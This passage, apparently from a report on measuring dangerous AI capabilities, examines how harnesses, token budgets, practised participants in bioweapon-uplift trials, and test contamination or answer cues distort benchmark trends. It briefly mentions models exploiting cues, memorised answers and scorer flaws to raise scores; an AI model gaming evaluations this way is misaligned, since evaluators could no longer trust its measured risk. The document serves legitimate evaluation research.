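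On the buffer-overflow tests, where the model has to write past the end of a block of memory, the top score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. This increase, often quoted as 5% to 100%, reflects both a better harness and more attempts. Glazunov and Brand's own runs of GPT-4 Turbo separate the two effects.

| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
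| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from the harness. The extra attempts with Meta's prompt produced only partial solutions, which earned half a point each because the answer happened to have the right length.

The effect was much smaller in the second set of tests. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy way to crash the programs and improved crash detection, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on its first attempt with Meta's prompt and 0.32 in Naptime. With 20 attempts, it scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 in Naptime.

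The effect also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on buffer overflows (0.21 instead of 0.19 after 20 attempts). Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only 0.26 until Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, after which it scored up to 0.72. They think smaller models struggled to combine so many tools reliably.

Part of that ability belongs to the target skill, since human hackers use debuggers too. Coping with a demand for bare JSON does not.

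A few months later, Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, which the developers fixed the same day. The agent had changed by then, so this doesn't show what GPT-4 Turbo could have done. Glazunov and Brand also thought models needed substantial progress before they would matter in security researchers' daily work. But Meta's low buffer-overflow score was poor evidence of safety, because it mostly reflected how Meta had asked the question.

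A similar gap appeared on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests how well models work autonomously. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) compares scores on the same subset of tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in METR's, a difference ten times as large as the improvement from Sonnet 3.6 to its successor, Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test. Comparing METR's score for the older model with Anthropic's for the newer one would show a steep decline. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the harness may not explain the whole gap.

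### Two small corrections at Anthropic

Most software problems have smaller effects. When Anthropic updated its biology tests for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it fixed a few tool-call errors that had gone unnoticed and affected its earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.8. It published revised scores for Opus 4.8 and described the differences as very minor. On the VCT, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 in the June card, still below the 0.50 of the older Opus 4.7. So tool-call errors can affect a test without explaining why one model scores lower than another.

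The later VCT update had a more visible effect. It reversed the order of Opus 5 (0.59 before, 0.55 after) and Mythos 5 (0.56 before, 0.59 after), although neither model had changed. If the old version had lowered both models' scores by not supporting their reasoning settings, both scores should have risen after the update, but Opus 5's fell. Chance is a more plausible explanation. Suppose the test had 300 questions and each model answered each question once. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, would be √(0.57 × 0.43 / 300) ≈ 0.029 for each score. Opus 5 went from a lead of 0.03 to a deficit of 0.04, a swing of 0.07. Because the swing involves four scores, its standard error would be about 0.057, and chance alone would produce a swing at least this large about one time in five.

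This calculation probably overstates the noise, because the models answered the same questions and Anthropic averaged over several trials. Anthropic also publishes 95% intervals, computed by resampling the results. Anthropic seems right that the differences don't matter for CB-1, since all four scores are more than double the expert average.

The version still matters for reading a trend. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the new version, 0.01 lower than Mythos 5 on the same version. Comparing that score with the 0.56 that Anthropic published for Mythos 5 in June would suggest a small gain instead.

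### How much harnesses matter now

Several studies from 2026 ran the same models in different harnesses, mostly on ordinary coding and office work. In *ShellBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, 8.2 points below its average across five harnesses. Unfamiliar conventions might explain the difference, although the study didn't isolate their effect. In another harness, OpenClaw, models typically scored within a point or two of their averages. *OfficePrism* (2026) compared each of ten models' scores in its best and worst of five harnesses, in two set-ups, and found a median gap of 8.6 points.

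The gap between the best and worst harness exaggerates the effect of the harness, because scores also vary between runs in the same one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared changes of harness with plain reruns and found real effects for some pairings of model and harness, but a harness that helped one model could hurt another. Small samples add to the problem. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, which is four tasks out of 15. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points on 50 tasks, and chance could explain all but the largest. The number of tokens used per solved task varied far more, by a factor of 40.

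*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that the harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Variance shares make differences in success rate look smaller than they are, so this result conflicts less with the studies that found large effects than it seems to. If about half of all runs succeed, the total variance is 0.25, and 0.3% of it corresponds to a standard deviation of √(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 0.027, or roughly 3 percentage points between harnesses. The same calculation gives about 8 points between models.

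These results suggest that switching between competent modern harnesses usually moves a score by a few points. That is enough to carry a model across a nearby threshold, but it can't explain a doubled score. A badly connected harness can lower a score much more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

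Memory can also affect scores greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that tests general reasoning, not dangerous skills. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again on every move.

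OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to continue from a summary when the record gets too long. When OpenAI set up the test to allow both, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the benchmark's organisers later found a similar effect with the next model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long records.

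| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and long records summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaderboard | 7.8% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard result.

The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this mistake in its own launch coverage. Most of the apparent 92-point gain can't be due to the change of harness, because 55 points remain when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 come from changing Astra's harness. The right-hand column also shows a gain of about 62 points between the models, though on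 different games.

Some of the 55 points could still come from better handling of the Standard harness. ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote unusually precise notes in a compact shorthand of its own, and good notes are especially useful when the harness discards everything else. But notes should matter less in a harness that preserves the reasoning, and Astra was far ahead of Sol with that kind of harness too.

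### Token and time budgets

A harness also ends a run when it reaches a limit on tokens, time or steps. Evaluators set these limits because long runs cost money, and a model that reaches one before finishing gets the same zero as one that made no progress.

The token budget matters a great deal in cyber tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling raised the models' success rate on AISI's tasks by about the same amount, and the models solved around 8% of those tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so many attackers could afford one.

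The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less reliable because it probably extrapolates beyond the tasks in AISI's suite, the longest of which was 12 hours according to an earlier AISI post.

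Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger token budget. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first, and newer models have the most to gain on those tasks. A fixed low budget therefore makes progress look slower than it is, whereas a benign explanation would require an artefact that makes it look faster.

Raising the token budget for each new model without retesting older ones exaggerates progress. AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If an older model were tested at 2 million tokens and its successor at 50 million, the score could rise sixfold even if the two models were equally good.

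Larger budgets don't help on every test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models in a shared harness with budgets far above the usual ones. Extending the usual budget added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, though the gain varied widely between models. It added only 0.3 points on both the medical test HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget was already large. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In those tasks, the models got feedback on whether a submission was correct, which makes further attempts more useful. An attacker often gets such feedback too, since a working exploit gives them access.

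Anthropic's biology tests give less information about budgets. In an extended version of the RNA task, models had 24 hours of tool time instead of two, two million tokens instead of one, and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in this version, but the design can't separate the effect of the extra budget from the effect of the reports.

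### A common harness or the best one

The most direct way to control for changes in the software is to run the old and new models in one harness, with the same tools, prompts and budget. This measures how much better the new model does under those conditions, so it is the right test of whether a published trend comes from the models.

Using the same harness for every model can still favour one of them. Even a minimal interface penalised Sol for relying on memory that OpenAI had trained it to use. McFadyen and colleagues point out more generally that comparable conditions don't guarantee that a test shows everything a model can do.

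Evaluators can instead give each model its best harness. This measures how much a capable person could get out of the model, which matters more for judging danger, since an attacker has no reason to use the evaluator's software. But if engineers spend a month tuning the harness for the new model and an afternoon on the old one, the difference in scores partly reflects their work. Picking the highest of several scores can also favor a harness that was merely lucky. *Harness-Bench* (2026) addresses this by choosing a harness on some tasks and measuring the gain on others, keeping tasks that share a grading template in the same group.

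Who can get the best harness also matters. Security specialists built Naptime, which a beginner could not have done in 2024. A score from such a harness is better evidence of what a skilled team could do with a model than of how much the model would help a beginner. But ChatGPT uses the settings that tripled Sol's score, so almost anyone can benefit from them.

Just as evaluators can use a common harness, they can give every model the same budget. A sweep, which runs each model at several budgets and plots the scores, is more informative. If the new model leads at every budget, a change of budget can't explain its lead. If its scores are still rising at the highest budget, the top score is only a lower bound on its capability. AISI found that Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. Sweeps take a lot of compute because the most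 informative runs are the longest.

Warm-up tasks test whether a model can use the tools, without requiring the skill being measured. The model might have to open a file, run a supplied script, find a given word in a long output and submit it. Suppose an old model completes 70% of these tasks and its successor 98%, while their scores on a hacking test are 20% and 28%. Dividing each hacking score by the warm-up score gives about 29% for both models, which would suggest that the whole rise came from handling the tools. This calculation assumes that tool failures are equally common in both kinds of task, but they are probably more common in long hacking runs. Even so, a low hacking score shouldn't reassure evaluators if the model often fails the warm-up tasks.

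Evaluators can also count unreadable commands, tool crashes and timeouts separately from wrong answers. *When Agents Fail* (2026) distinguishes completing a run properly from achieving the task, and finds that different pairings of model and harness do best on each. So a falling error count doesn't guarantee a rising score. Discarding every run that contains an error could also remove real failures, because a model that lacks the skill may try strange commands when it gets stuck. Failed runs also tend to be longer, which gives them more chances to produce an error. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run used 1.6 to 2 times as many output tokens as the typical successful one. Repairing the fault and running the task again is better than discarding the run.

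Evaluators should also retest the older model with the repaired software. If its score rises as much as the new model's, the trend was an artefact and the older model already had the skill, as in the hypothetical hacking test whose harness crashed. Sol's jump from 13.3% to 38.3% is a real example, because it happened without any training.

Familiarity with tools is a weaker benign explanation when the gain comes from new training. A model that has learned to use a debugger can do something its predecessor could not do alone. The predecessor might have managed with a person correcting its commands, but only a test would show that. The explanation also fails if the harness supplies the difficult part of the solution, because the score then reflects the skill of whoever built the harness.

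Anthropic says that better harnesses and prompts partly fixed the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, but that gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort.

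## Practised users in trials with people

In an uplift trial, participants decide what to ask the model, which answers to trust and when to give up. Those who do this well get more help from the same model. A later trial can therefore show more uplift because its participants are better at using chatbots, even if the model is no better at biology or hacking.

### How an uplift trial runs

The organisers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, such as students with almost no laboratory training. They randomly assign each person to a model group, which may use the model and the internet, or a control group, which may use only the internet. They do this because keen chatbot users would probably pick the model group if they could choose. Both groups get the same task and time limit, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model.

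Some trials are very small. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 trial on acquiring bioweapons gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan. The model group used a version of Claude without its safeguards, and Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. In a group of eight, one unusually skilled user who scores 40 points above everyone else raises the group's average by five points.

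Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial similar on average. This year's participants can still differ from last year's, and that difference can bias a comparison between trials.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let C be the control group's average score, and M the average score of the group with the model. Then

uplift as a difference = M − C

uplift as a ratio = M ÷ C

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio as the main measure because it has no units and allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model lets people do something they could not do before. In a small trial, however, this may be chance. If 5% of people could do the task with only the internet, a control group of ten would have no successes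 about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

A low control score inflates the ratio. A rise from 2% to 10% is fivefold but means only eight more people in a hundred succeed, while a rise from 40% to 80% is twofold and means forty more do. The control score also caps the ratio. With a control score of 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4, which is why Anthropic's fivefold threshold for Claude Opus 4 was puzzling.

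### Novices on written biology tasks

The two measures can rank the same results differently, as they do in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 57 biology novices worked on problems from eight sets of tasks, all on paper or on a computer. Ten of them, from mostly non-scientific backgrounds such as film and English literature, answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, typically did one longer task each, either with models or with only the internet. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude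 Opus 4.

People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The table shows four of the results.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.226 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.309 | 4.0 |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | 0.611 | 4.7 |
| Long-form virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 | 0.9 |

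Among the three tasks where models helped, the VCT has the largest ratio and the smallest difference. Its ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the score without models. If one person without models answered each of the 60 questions, a score of 0.051 means about three right answers. With two, the ratio would have been about 8.

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This seems to be a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures, since they describe the interval that way. Their adjusted accuracies are about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a gain of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.5, which is still large. Better prose can't explain the gain on the multiple-choice tests.

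Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The experts could use only the internet and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas novices had up to an hour and a half on the VCT. The comparison therefore exaggerates how far the models raised novices above experts.

The best model working alone often beat novices who had models, and this is the most informative result about practice. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, another biology test, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone, though a few participants had found some of that exam's questions online.

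### What practised users do differently

On the molecular-biology test, a novice who copied out the models' answers would have scored nearly twice what the novices actually scored. The same models could therefore have produced much more uplift without anyone learning more biology. About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. A later group that trusts chatbots more could therefore do better on such a test without being any better at writing prompts.

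Trusting the model helps only when it is right, so a practised user is probably someone who can tell when to accept its answers and when to challenge them. That is harder to learn than always accepting or always challenging them.

Participants in later trials are likely to have more experience with AI. A Pew survey found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by mid-2025, about double the share in 2023. Some of the biology novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had already worked on prompt engineering or on testing language models.

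People also learn during a trial. The assignments in that study add up to about 40 tasks for each of the ten people who worked for two months, roughly half of them done with models. By the last week, they had far more practice than someone in a two-day trial. If an organiser invites the same people back to test the next model, they will already have that practice when they start.

Practice is a weaker explanation when two trials are only a few months apart. The average number of fatal errors in Anthropic's virology trials fell by 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the company published the two results within about two months of each other. The public can't have become much better at using chatbots in that time. But the groups were small, so one could have contained more skilled users by chance. If a skilled user makes four fewer fatal errors than an unskilled one, raising the share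 of skilled users from 30% to 60% would lower the average by 1.2, about half of the observed drop.

### The old model with new participants

Evaluators can measure how much of a gain comes from the participants rather than the model by giving the old model to some of the new participants. Suppose a trial asks beginners to find faults in pendulum clocks and marks them out of 100. The organisers run it in 2025 with one model and in 2026 with its successor. In 2026 they also give a third group the 2025 model.

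| Invented average scores | 2025 participants | 2026 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20 | 24 |
| Old model | 35 | 46 |
| New model | not tested | 54 |

Without the extra group, we would see uplift double from 15 points (35 − 20) to 30 (54 − 24) and probably credit the new model. But the old model now gives 22 points of uplift (46 − 24). We can split the rise accordingly:

rise in uplift = (new model's uplift − old model's uplift, both with new people) + (old model's uplift with new people − its uplift with old people)

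15 = (30 − 22) + (22 − 15) = 8 + 7

So the model accounts for 8 points of the rise and the people for 7. The ratios are 1.75 in 2025, 1.92 for the old model in 2026 and 2.25 for the new one, and by this measure the people account for only a third of the increase. Evaluators should choose the measure before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick whichever supports their explanation.

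Chance makes the split uncertain. With 30 people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the 8 points attributed to the model runs from about 0 to 16. The share attributed to the people is even less certain because it depends on four group averages instead of two.

The 2025 participants might also have gained more or less from the new model than the 2026 participants did. If the new model is easier for beginners to use, it would have helped the 2025 group more. Nobody can test this in 2026, because the 2025 participants have had another year of practice.

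The 7 points are an artefact when used as evidence that the new model is more capable, but they still reflect real help. If the 2026 participants resemble today's attackers, the old model is now more useful to an attacker than its original trial suggested.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Practice seems to have mattered less in the laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. They got safety training but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

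The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core steps in making a virus from its genetic code. The model group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before assessment, so the assessors could not tell who had used a model.

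Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The completion rate was therefore 1.4 percentage points lower with models, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they therefore pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling of the chance of success.

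Other results suggest the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked across four of the tasks.

Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models. Their use still varied from almost no tokens to 1.4 million per person. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though asking about a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped. People who used the models more were not detectably more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Self-reported experience with language models did not detectably change the uplift either. These results are some evidence against a large practice effect, but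 token counts measure use rather than skill, and a confused person may ask many questions.

### Why the laboratory gains were smaller

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual and visual skills, which are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models also made mistakes that a novice could not catch. In the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to models requested materials sooner but were no better at requesting the right ones.

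Time probably explains part of the gap too. Control participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had an hour and a half to answer a typical virology question, while those in the laboratory had up to 156 hours, enough to read a great deal and watch many videos. A longer deadline lets the control group catch up on knowledge and so lowers the ratio. In cell culture, half of the model group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45. If the trial had stopped between those dates, the models would have looked more useful.

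The long-form virology task fits this explanation. Every participant received the key scientific paper, and models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models would have helped with the search, but handing out the paper made it unnecessary. The laboratory participants may also have started with more knowledge, since half of them studied biological subjects.

The two studies are therefore good evidence that a large gain on written questions need not lead to a similar gain at the bench. They can't show how much smaller the laboratory gain is, because they differ in participants, tasks, time and what counts as success. Nine completions are also far too few to show that models make no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that evaluators decide in advance which effect would be dangerous and test whether the data exclude it. The laboratory trial excludes their example, a fivefold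 uplift, for a typical task. It can't exclude a doubling, and whether that would be tolerable is a harder question.

The result also applies only to the models and users of mid-2025. Anthropic's models have since improved on the VCT, and a model that stops giving wrong DNA sequences could remove one of the obstacles that novices met. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But they also gave participants an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so even the few who finished did not show that they could run such a project alone.

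### Adding an AI specialist to the team

One way to deal with uneven skill is to give every team someone who already knows how to use the model, as Anthropic did in its crop-disease exercise of September 2026.

Giving every team an equally skilled AI user makes the results less noisy. Suppose plan scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, with differences in skill at using AI contributing 9 points and everything else contributing 12 (the variances of independent sources add, so 9² + 12² = 15²). If every team's user were equally skilled, the standard deviation would fall to 12 and the trial would need 36% fewer teams for the same precision, which is valuable when each team needs a scarce expert and two days of work.

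Pairing a biologist with an AI specialist also changes which attacker the trial represents. The two form a small, organised team, and a lone student may get much less from the same model. For CB-2, which concerns replacing scarce experts in the development of novel weapons, the pairing seems reasonable, because a group with money could find a skilled AI user more easily than a leading virologist. For CB-1, which concerns people with only a basic technical background, the pairing could overstate the help most of them would get. But it would test the most capable people in that category well, and a safety decision may need to cover them.

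Comparing a trial that has specialists with an earlier one that didn't would be a mistake, because the specialists could account for the whole rise in scores. Evaluators could run some teams in the new trial without a specialist and publish both results. The difference would show how much expert use adds, and the results from teams without a specialist could be compared with the earlier trial.

### Separating practice from the model

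Evaluators can start by measuring participants' experience with AI. Hong and colleagues used questionnaires, which are cheap, but people who use chatbots every day may overrate their skill, so a practical test is better. Everyone could spend an hour on a harmless problem with the same older model, and evaluators could score the results. If evaluators repeat this test at every trial, a rising average shows that the participants have improved. They can also compare uplift between people with similar scores. The test gives some practice, so both groups should take it.

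Equal training gives all participants the same minimum level of skill. Training them before they are assigned to groups, as Hong and colleagues did, is best because the course then can't make the groups differ. But training doesn't remove differences between participants from different years. A four-hour course may teach a 2025 participant a lot and a 2027 participant almost nothing, and the 2027 participant would still be more skilled afterwards. Hong and colleagues think stronger and more frequent training might help people get more from the models.

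In a crossover design, each person works both with and without the model, on different tasks. This controls for stable differences between people, such as general intelligence, and lets a small group produce useful data. It also helps detect the effect of practice. If the model stays the same but uplift grows from the first ten tasks to the last ten, the participants have probably learned to use it better. This check only works if the organisers keep the models fixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it.

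The main problem with crossovers is that people can't unlearn the biology they pick up from the model. It helps them on later tasks without the model, which raises the control score and understates uplift. This matters more for laboratory work than for separate quiz questions, because someone who has learned to keep cells alive with the model's help is no longer a beginner in the second half of the trial.

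Vaccaro and colleagues recommend running the model alone as a third condition, because it shows whether people add anything to the model's answers. Suppose the old and new models score the same alone in the same harness, but people do much better with the new one. Practice could explain this, but so could clearer explanations or more useful questions for beginners from the new model. Distinguishing these causes requires a group that uses the old model.

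That group also addresses the lack of a placebo for a language model, a problem that Zhang and colleagues mention. People in a control group know that they have no model and may try less hard. With two models behind the same interface, organisers can avoid telling participants which one they have, though some may guess from the quality of the answers. This requires the old model to remain available, so developers should keep the versions they used in major trials.

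Each trial also needs a fresh control group. In the clock example, the internet-only score rose from 20 to 24, so reusing the 2025 controls would have overstated the new model's uplift by four points. A trial can also understate uplift if its controls use AI. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and both biology studies had to keep these away from the controls. Even with blocks on the laboratory's devices and network, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group said they had occasionally used AI tools for the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but in a trial with ten controls, four such people could hide much of the uplift.

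## Training towards the test

A developer may train a model on thousands of exam questions, or a web crawler may collect the test and its answers as training data. Either can raise the model's score without improving the skill the test is meant to measure.

### Four routes to a right answer

A model can memorise test questions and their answers because much of its training text comes from the web, where people post both in forums, papers and code repositories. Training on such a page makes the model more likely to produce that answer after that question, whether or not it understands the subject. A model that can solve 40% of a test and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of it would score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46%.

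A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. An old model's score can therefore rise without further training if someone has posted the answers since its last attempt. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data or search results, so the term covers both memorised questions and answers found by search.

Format practice teaches a model how to take a test without showing it the test's own questions. Training on other multiple-choice questions teaches it to compare lettered options and reply with a letter, and training with similar tools teaches it to operate a test harness. Its score may then rise because it can use knowledge it already had.

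Finally, the wording of the options can give the answer away. For example, question-writers may make the correct option longer than the others. A model that has learned to look for such cues gains points on questions it couldn't otherwise answer.

None of this requires a developer to intend anything. Crawlers collect pages automatically, developers add question-and-answer data because they want models that answer questions well, and the people who write a test put the cues in by accident. (Exploiting a flaw in the scorer during a run is a separate problem.)

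### What the options give away

Consider a question about baking: why do bakers cut the top of a loaf before it goes into the oven?

- A. To save salt
- B. To let the loaf expand along a chosen line, so that it doesn't burst at the side
- C. To make the oven hotter
- D. To always keep air out

Someone who has never baked would probably choose B. It is the longest option and the only one that includes a reason, while D contains the word "always", which often marks a wrong answer. Question writers easily create such patterns because they add qualifications to make the right answer accurate, which wrong answers don't need.

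Let k be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, and g its success rate when it guesses. Then

score = k + (1 − k) × g

A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. If it instead guesses using a rule such as "pick the longest", and the rule is right 46% of the time, it scores about 68%. A successor that learned this rule but no new answers would therefore gain almost 13 points.

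Evaluators can measure how much the cues help with a choices-only check, which shows a model the answer options without the question. With four options, random guessing scores 25%, so a score well above that means the options themselves contain information about the correct answer.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, checked whether WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, could be answered without reading the questions. They were training small models on data without text about biological threats, and wanted to know whether the models lacked that knowledge. Choosing the longest option was right 46% of the time. Three larger models that saw only the answer options scored 55%, 51% and 50%.

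All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently at those rates, that would have happened on only about 180 questions, so some questions seem to have contained clues to their answers that all three models could use. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

The evaluators also tried a cloze version, which removes the options from the prompt. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer after the question, corrected for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of options, such as those that include "all of the above".

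| Model | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without biothreat text (stricter filter) | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | near chance |
| Same design, unfiltered text | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Removing the guessable questions lowered every score by 5 to 10 points, but it didn't shrink the gaps between the unfiltered model and the two stronger ones. Llama's lead over the unfiltered model was 19.6 points on the full test and 21.4 on the remaining questions. If these two models were two generations from one developer, the cues that made questions guessable would have inflated both scores but wouldn't explain the rise.

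The cloze version halved Llama's lead to about 10 points. Half of the lead may have come from skill at comparing options. Alternatively, the lead may have shrunk because all the cloze scores are closer to the 25% expected by chance, which leaves less room for differences.

The removed questions also tested some knowledge of biology. Filtering texts on biological threats out of the training data lowered the score on them by 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the remaining questions. If answering them took only test-taking tricks, the filtering should have made little difference. One of the removed questions asks what an enzyme does in flu viruses. The correct option is the longest, but it is also the only one that describes the enzyme correctly, so a virologist could pick it without seeing the question.

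A model familiar with the language of biology may also find test cues easier to use. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on text with deliberately false claims about biological threats. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although false text can hardly teach correct facts. They suspect that training on biology-related text helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

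A choices-only check therefore removes some questions that measure the target skill. It also keeps any question whose cue at least one of the three models missed, and a stronger model may detect more cues. Publishing scores on both the full and reduced tests seems better than treating the reduced test's score as the true one.

Question-writers can also try to avoid cues in the first place. When O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions, they told it to try not to make the correct option the longest. But if the correct option is never the longest, a model can rule out the longest option and guess right a third of the time.

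### The same practice for every model

Removing cues doesn't correct for practice with the test format. A newer model may have answered millions of multiple-choice questions in training and an older one hardly any. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes giving every model the same practice before comparing them. It compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes in general took it up.

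They took 56 models and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when technical reports began to mention exam-like material in the training data. The models took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To compare old and new models fairly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted an equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + noise

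Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in the main training, and c is the level below which models do no better than guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

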